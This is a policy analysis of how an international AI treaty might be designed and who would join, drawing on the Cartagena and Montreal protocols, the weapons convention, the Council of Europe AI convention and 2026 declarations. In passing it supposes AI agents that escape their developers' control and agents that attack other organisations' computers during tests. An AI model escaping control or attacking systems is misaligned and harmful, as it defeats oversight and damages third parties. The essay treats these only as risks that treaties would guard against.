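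### Why the rules became weaker

Scholars who have followed this trend, which they call de-legalisation, attribute it mainly to changed economic interests. In the 1990s most developing countries had little or no biotechnology industry, so they saw modified crops as a risk from abroad. The European Union also wanted strict international rules, partly because its own were strict and its companies lagged behind American ones. Together, the developing countries and the EU outnumbered the countries that exported modified crops.

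That coalition has since broken up. Brazil has become a major producer and now wants the convention to do less on biotechnology. China and India have large industries of their own, and the EU is loosening its rules on some edited crops. African governments increasingly see biotechnology as a way to raise yields, and some are considering gene drives against disease. Environmental campaigners have largely moved on to climate change. Negotiators also no longer include biosafety in the package deals where they trade progress on one subject for concessions on another.

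On a more hopeful reading, weak rules often come before strong ones. Governments adopted voluntary guidelines on genetic resources in 2002 and the binding Nagoya Protocol eight years later. The recent decisions on sequence data might develop in the same way, since governments have at least agreed to continue working on them. Biosafety gives less reason for hope, because influential states have tried to shrink the agenda.

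Lighter rules could also be a sensible response to decades of experience with modified crops, as industry argues. This may justify leaving crops alone, but not slow work on gene drives or modified fish, where there is much less experience.

The explanation from interests weakens the case for agreeing on an AI convention now and leaving the strict duties for later. Many governments have no leading AI company today and might accept firm limits on other countries' models. In ten years, some will have an industry to protect. Negotiators who wait would have better evidence, but they could lose the majority they need to act on it. A serious accident might make governments more willing to accept strict duties, as the ozone hole did, but negotiators can't plan on one.

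### Autonomous weapons as a test under way

States are now trying to add an AI protocol to an existing framework convention, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Each of its five protocols covers a particular category of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

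The protocol on blinding laser weapons shows that states can adopt a protocol before armies put a weapon into wide use. Government experts began preparing in 1994 for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in October 1995 states adopted the protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in July 1998. The negotiators had a clear effect to prohibit, few armies depended on the weapon, and the United States dropped its resistance shortly before the final session.

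Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, have none of these advantages. Governments have discussed them under the convention for more than ten years. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument, although American and Russian delegates pushed to weaken the text. The next month Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a sixth protocol. Under their plan, an expert group would have met for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol that year.

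The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without accepting that plan. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The experts may recommend the text's legal status, so a binding protocol remains possible (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

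The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision that most states support. Løvold counts 130 countries in favour of a new treaty, and 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology is moving faster than diplomacy, according to CNA.

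Suppose the experts recommend a protocol and the parties adopt it at the end of 2028. If ratification took as long as it did for the laser protocol, the rules would take effect in the second half of 2031, and only for states that had ratified them.

Supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. States did this with landmines after reaching a weak compromise under the CCW in May 1996. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write a full ban, and they signed one fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China did not join. This suggests that states can move quickly when they stop waiting for objectors, but the resulting treaty may not bind the largest military powers.

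Weapons are a hard case because governments guard them more closely than consumer software. A protocol on medical chatbots would probably face less resistance, but one that limited the training of the most capable models might face as much as a weapons protocol, since those models are also useful to armies and intelligence services.

### What faster rules cost in consent

Drafters can speed up a convention by requiring each state's agreement less often, but every rule that does this gives states less control over their later obligations.

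| Rule | Example | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to technical annexes apply unless a state objects | Under the biodiversity convention, a party has one year to object | It must study every change in time, because silence counts as acceptance |
| A majority can tighten existing limits for everyone | Montreal adjustments | It may have to obey a limit that it voted against, or leave the treaty |
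| A majority can adopt an amendment, which each state then ratifies or ignores | Amendments in the ozone regime | Only the power to stop others from going ahead |
| The treaty sets a deadline for further rules | The Cartagena parties were to try to finish rules on liability within four years | Very little |

Safety rules for shipping became easier to update once a government's silence counted as acceptance. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted a series of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect. Under the 1974 convention, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments have since updated the convention many times.

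An opt-out annex, which binds states unless they object, favours those with large ministries, because a small authority could end up with duties it never examined. The Cartagena import procedure protects such an authority by not treating silence as consent. An AI convention could reduce the risk by letting countries below a certain income object late, though this would make obligations somewhat less uniform.

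A deeper objection to majority decisions is that a parliament approved the treaty but not the later change. In 2006 an American appeals court refused to enforce decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. It reasoned that Congress had not made those decisions law and that treating them as law would raise constitutional problems. The case illustrates how national courts may resist rules made at an international meeting, though it did not concern the adjustment procedure itself. A compromise for AI would be to let a majority impose urgent limits for eighteen months, after which they would lapse for any state that had not ratified them.

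Deadlines are easy to set but achieve little unless missing them has consequences. The Cartagena parties took more than six years to finish the liability rules instead of four, though the deadline may have kept the subject on the agenda. Parties would need a stronger incentive to complete Villalobos and Maas's list of required protocols, such as a basic set of rules that took effect automatically if they missed the date.

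Fast amendment procedures also have no effect unless states use them. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol can change Annex III by a two-thirds vote, subject to the one-year right to object, but they have never done so. An AI convention that copied the best amendment rules would still depend on enough states wanting to use them.

### Evidence to look for by 2028

The autonomous weapons talks will provide the most direct evidence. If the experts recommend a binding protocol and the parties adopt it in 2028 with the support of the main military powers, the case for a framework convention, even one with a consensus rule, will be much stronger. A voluntary text would suggest that an AI convention needs majority voting from the start.

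Researchers could also compare protocols with self-contained treaties more systematically. They could measure how long each global treaty since about 1970 took from the decision to negotiate to entry into force, and record how many major producers objected and which voting rule applied. If protocols took just as long after accounting for these differences, the claim that a standing conference saves time would be much weaker.

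Whether adjustments would be enough for AI depends on what kind of changes regulators need. Lawyers could sort every revision that the European Union, China and American states have made to their AI rules since 2023 into those that changed figures for things already covered and those that added new subjects. A Montreal-style procedure could make most of the changes if four out of five only involved new figures. If most concerned new subjects, such as agents or models trained on other models' answers, an AI protocol would need amending almost as soon as it took effect.

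## Would the states that build the most capable models join?

Even a protocol that is adopted quickly and updated easily binds only the states that ratify it. The United States and China build most of the leading AI models, so a treaty that neither joined would not cover most of the training that worries governments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's capacity, but the gap is so wide that better data would probably show the same overall pattern.

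Precedents from environmental treaties are mixed. Most large exporters of genetically modified crops stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol, but every country that made ozone-depleting chemicals eventually joined the Montreal Protocol.

### The exporters outside the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol has 173 parties. Of the six exporting countries in the Miami Group, only Uruguay has ratified it. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but did not ratify it, Australia never signed, and the United States has not joined the parent convention. In 2019 farmers in the United States, Argentina and Canada grew about 57 percent of the world's genetically modified crops by area.

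Under Article 24, parties may make separate agreements with non-parties, and must encourage them to join and to share information through the Biosafety Clearing-House. Shipments of LMOs between parties and non-parties must be consistent with the Protocol's objective, but they need not follow its procedures. An American seed company therefore has no duty under the Protocol to notify Kenya, but Kenya's own law can require notice and consent for modified seed from any country.

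Some exporting countries that haven't joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety have followed parts of it. In October 2003 the United States and Canada agreed with Mexico, a party, on shipping papers for modified grain. The agreement used the Protocol's "may contain" wording, but it let a buyer and seller treat a cargo as unmodified if at least 95 percent of it was. The American government has also posted many of its crop approvals in the Protocol's Biosafety Clearing-House. Article 24 encourages non-parties to share such information but cannot require them to.

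Importing countries' own laws have had more effect. The Swiss company Syngenta began selling an insect-resistant maize to American farmers for the 2011 season, before China had approved it for import. Chinese inspectors found it in American cargoes in November 2013, and China turned such cargoes away until it approved the maize in December 2014. The new maize had mixed with the rest of the crop, so farmers who had never planted it lost sales too. They and grain traders sued, and Syngenta agreed to pay about $1.5 billion.

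China is a party to the Protocol, but it got this result through its own approval law and the size of its market. A small importer with the same law could not have caused such large losses. The Protocol may still have helped small importers indirectly, since a UN programme helped over 100 countries draft biosafety laws to prepare them to join or implement it. For AI, this suggests that a receiving state needs a working national law whether or not the producing states ratify anything.

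### How the ozone treaty reached every country

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make staying outside expensive. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect, and to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties from 1993. The parties later extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits. South Korea, which exported products containing the chemicals, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the restrictions.

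China and India stayed out despite the trade measures, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund that covers the extra cost of complying. If converting a refrigerator factory cost $3 million but saved the owner $1 million in running costs, the fund would pay $2 million. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member state had ratified it.

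The fund would be fairly easy to copy for AI. It could pay for evaluators, computing power or access to tested models, which would give a country like Ghana a reason to join. The trade measures are harder to copy. The United States and most other large producers of the chemicals were in the Montreal Protocol from the start, so countries outside it risked losing both their supplies and their customers. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, a ban on trade with non-parties would cut the members off from many of the best models.

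The United States has joined environmental treaties when they suited its industry or matched its existing law. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol by 69 votes to 27, just over the two-thirds it needed. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they sold replacements for the chemicals it restricts. In 2013 the government joined the Minamata Convention on mercury without asking the Senate, since existing laws let it meet the treaty's duties. To join an AI treaty the same way, a president would probably first need a federal law on advanced AI.

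### What the Council of Europe gave up to win signatures

The Council of Europe's framework convention is the first binding treaty on AI, and its negotiators tried hard to keep the United States in. The treaty requires AI activities to respect human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability, reliability and safe innovation. According to the Council of Europe, people significantly affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions and to complain to an authority. States must also repeatedly assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and be able to ban particular uses.

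These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the treaty's provisions directly and taking other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on this point. Norway will apply the provisions directly, the European Union (EU) will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

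*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, traces this choice to American pressure. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported it. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, but gave way. EU members would have to follow the AI Act anyway, so they lost little by accepting a weaker treaty with more signatories.

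Hoxtell says the result leaves most private activity outside the treaty. This is slightly overstated, because under the treaty text on lagen.nu each party "shall address risks and impacts" from private companies too. A state that ratifies cannot ignore companies, but it has wide discretion over what to do about them. Company representatives seem not to have been very worried, since Hoxtell found that they largely limited their input once it was clear that the treaty would not create new direct obligations for them.

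The positions were reversed on national security. American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because that would make it harder for governments that don't respect human rights, such as China's, to join. EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in the treaty. The final text leaves out national defence altogether. It also exempts activities that protect national security, although they must respect international law and democratic institutions.

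Research and development are also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption would probably cover most training runs for advanced models. A lawyer could argue that the exception covers a test in which agents attack another organisation's computers, but the drafters did not write the rule with such an incident in mind.

These concessions have won signatures but almost no ratifications so far. By 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. Even if four more states had ratified the day after that count, it could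 not have taken effect before February 2027.

Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay in ratification, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. In his view, governments gain a reputation for supporting AI regulation as soon as they sign. Ratifying would require parliamentary work and would set up the convention's Conference of the Parties, which could not punish anyone but would interpret the treaty and review how states apply it. Governments may prefer to keep the reputation and avoid the review.

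China, India and Russia took no part in negotiating the treaty. Hoxtell considered American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who rescinded the executive order that had guided his predecessor's negotiators. The drafters weakened the treaty's duties to win an American signature that may never lead to membership. But the United States would have been just as unlikely to ratify a stronger text, which would probably have lost other signatures too. The flexible text may still be worthwhile if Britain, Canada and Japan ratify it.

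The convention currently offers little to states outside this group. Ghana has shown interest in observing the Council of Europe's AI committee, but it could join the convention only after the convention is in force and all the parties agree to invite it.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The United States has openly opposed international control of AI. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord's main elements are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is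 voluntary and gives other countries no rights.

China has been friendlier to a UN role. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN and stressed every country's equal right to develop AI. It has also promoted its own organisation, WAICO. But China could support an institution without accepting limits on its own models. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks China is determined not to miss another industrial revolution after the humiliation that followed the last one.

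In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI alongside their incident channel. According to Axios, the American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The dialogue creates no duties, but it is the only forum in which the two main producing states have agreed to discuss these risks regularly with each other.

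Balakrishnan made the most direct suggestion of a framework convention at the UN General Assembly on 26 September. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he urged states to consider every option and gave a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards as one example. He did not table a draft or ask for a vote. He thought it was too late to halt AI development, and wanted an institution to do for AI some of what existing bodies do for telecommunications and nuclear energy. He believed that any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework.

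Finland and Norway had launched a separate declaration five days earlier. Its text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. It asks UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Garekar describes the declaration as a call for binding oversight, but the text does not use the word "binding".

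Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. The United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, argued that safeguards of some kind would benefit both Washington and Beijing, in an interview relayed by SBS News' Korean report *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. He personally favoured a UN body like the nuclear agency, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea simply because it involved the UN. Norway's prime minister hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the issue.

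France and Britain did sign the next declaration, at a meeting in Paris on 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

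The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers committed to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. All the signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but they left open whether a new "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it would cover. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk.

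| Government | Council of Europe convention, October 2026 | Finland–Norway declaration, at launch | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Signed, not ratified | No | Yes |
| France | Through the EU, which has ratified | No, though the president of the European Commission signed | Yes |
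| Japan | Signed, not ratified | No | Yes |
| Canada | Signed, not ratified | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration in Paris although their own government did not. They may therefore accept testing and incident-reporting requirements from a group of foreign governments before the United States accepts a treaty. But a company can withdraw from a declaration at any time, and the commitments on outside evaluation apply only where "appropriate".

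### Wait for the producing states

One strategy is to keep negotiating until the United States and China agree to a text, and perhaps to require both to ratify it before it takes effect. They control most AI training, so a treaty without them might create a false sense of safety. Waiting for them would also keep other states from taking on duties that gave foreign competitors an advantage.

The law of the sea shows that concessions to powerful states may not persuade all of them to join a treaty. The United States and other industrialised countries rejected the seabed mining rules in the UN's 1982 convention, and in 1994 negotiators rewrote those rules largely to satisfy them. Most of the missing states then joined, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, the most influential of them, signed the revised rules but has still not ratified them. The Council of Europe's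 negotiators may have had a similar experience.

Waiting would make sense for a state without its own advanced models if it expected the states that build them to accept real duties soon. Otherwise, waiting would leave it with a weaker text and no protection in the meantime. While it waited, it could write a national law and train evaluators, which the experience of maize importers suggests would be useful with or without a treaty.

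### Begin without them and use market access

Another strategy is for willing states to conclude a treaty now and admit to their markets only companies that follow its rules. This resembles LaForge and Orr's middle-power plan, but in treaty form. The treaty could start quickly, and its members could write the rules before more of them had AI industries to protect.

Whether this pressure worked would depend on what the members demanded. Suppose a company has annual sales of $40 billion, of which $6 billion, or 15 percent, comes from the members. If they demanded an independent test that cost $50 million a year and delayed sales to them by two months, the delay would cost the company at most $1 billion, and it would probably accept. If they demanded that it stop training larger models, the whole $40 billion would be affected, and the company might prefer to leave their markets.

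AI companies are also less exposed than the American maize trade was, because they can usually close a service in one country and keep operating elsewhere. Setting conditions on market access is therefore a fairly good way to get tests, documents and local safeguards, but a poor way to control training or prevent an attack from a server in a non-member state.

Members would also have to consider retaliation. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. A large group could resist such pressure better than a single country, but it would still need to treat foreign and domestic models alike to have a good defence under trade law.

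States without advanced models would gain the most influence under this strategy, because they could help write the rules and share test results. They would also be most at risk of losing useful services. A fund like the ozone fund could make membership safer for poorer countries by paying for alternatives if a leading company withdrew. Members would have to finance the fund without the United States, and voluntary payments like the Cali Fund's would be a poor model.

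### Let the producing states agree first

The United States and China could also negotiate a short agreement between themselves and open it to others later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this in July 1963, when their negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Over 100 other states later joined. France and China did not, and they continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

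The speed is a little misleading, because the three governments had discussed a ban since the 1950s. They also left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. An American–Chinese agreement might likewise start with commitments that each side can check without seeing the other's model weights, such as promptly warning each other about escaped agents, and leave the harder question of training limits for later.

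This seems the most direct route to limits on training, since the two governments already have authority over the main companies and data centres. But they could also agree on rules that protected their own lead. Other states would have the best chance of changing the text before the two governments had settled it. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In later negotiations, states without such weapons secured a clause requiring the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The clause sets no deadline, and many of those states complain that the nuclear powers have not honoured it.

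A country like Ghana would benefit if the two producer states made their companies safer, even without a vote. It should ask early for a duty to warn third countries, access to safety findings, and a right to join on equal terms. Without these, an agreement might reduce the danger of a catastrophe but do nothing about bad medical advice or fraud in Ghana.

States can pursue more than one strategy at once. A group of states could require tests for the services it buys while the United States and China discuss warnings and training. This would suit most receiving states better than waiting, though an aggressive market ban might make the United States less willing to join a common treaty later.

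### Votes and ratifications to watch

A General Assembly vote on whether to begin negotiating Singapore's proposed convention would show more clearly than another declaration whether the states that build the most capable models might join. Sponsors should name at least one binding duty in the mandate, such as reporting serious incidents, because states could vote for "safe AI" in general without committing to anything. Other states would have much more reason to wait for the United States and China if both supported the mandate, and good reason to proceed without them if both opposed it.

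The Council of Europe's convention tests whether exemptions persuade states to join. Britain, Canada and Japan supported the flexible rules on companies, so the text should suit them. If none of them has ratified it by the end of 2027, negotiators elsewhere should be more reluctant to drop duties in exchange for signatures.

Governments could use a modest rule to test whether access to their markets gives them leverage over AI companies. At least ten countries would require the same independent test before a company released a new model to their users. Researchers could then record which companies complied, which withdrew, and whether those that complied used the same safeguards elsewhere. They should also track any retaliation. Wide compliance would support a treaty on AI services that didn't include the producing states, but it would be little evidence of whether the same countries could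 limit training.

For the American–Chinese route, how the two governments handle the next serious incident will matter more than the name of their dialogue. Investigators should establish when the developer told its own government, when that government used the channel to the other, and whether affected third countries were warned. A wider agreement could build on the channel if the warning reached all of them within a day. If only Washington and Beijing learned of the incident, other countries would need their own treaty right to be told.
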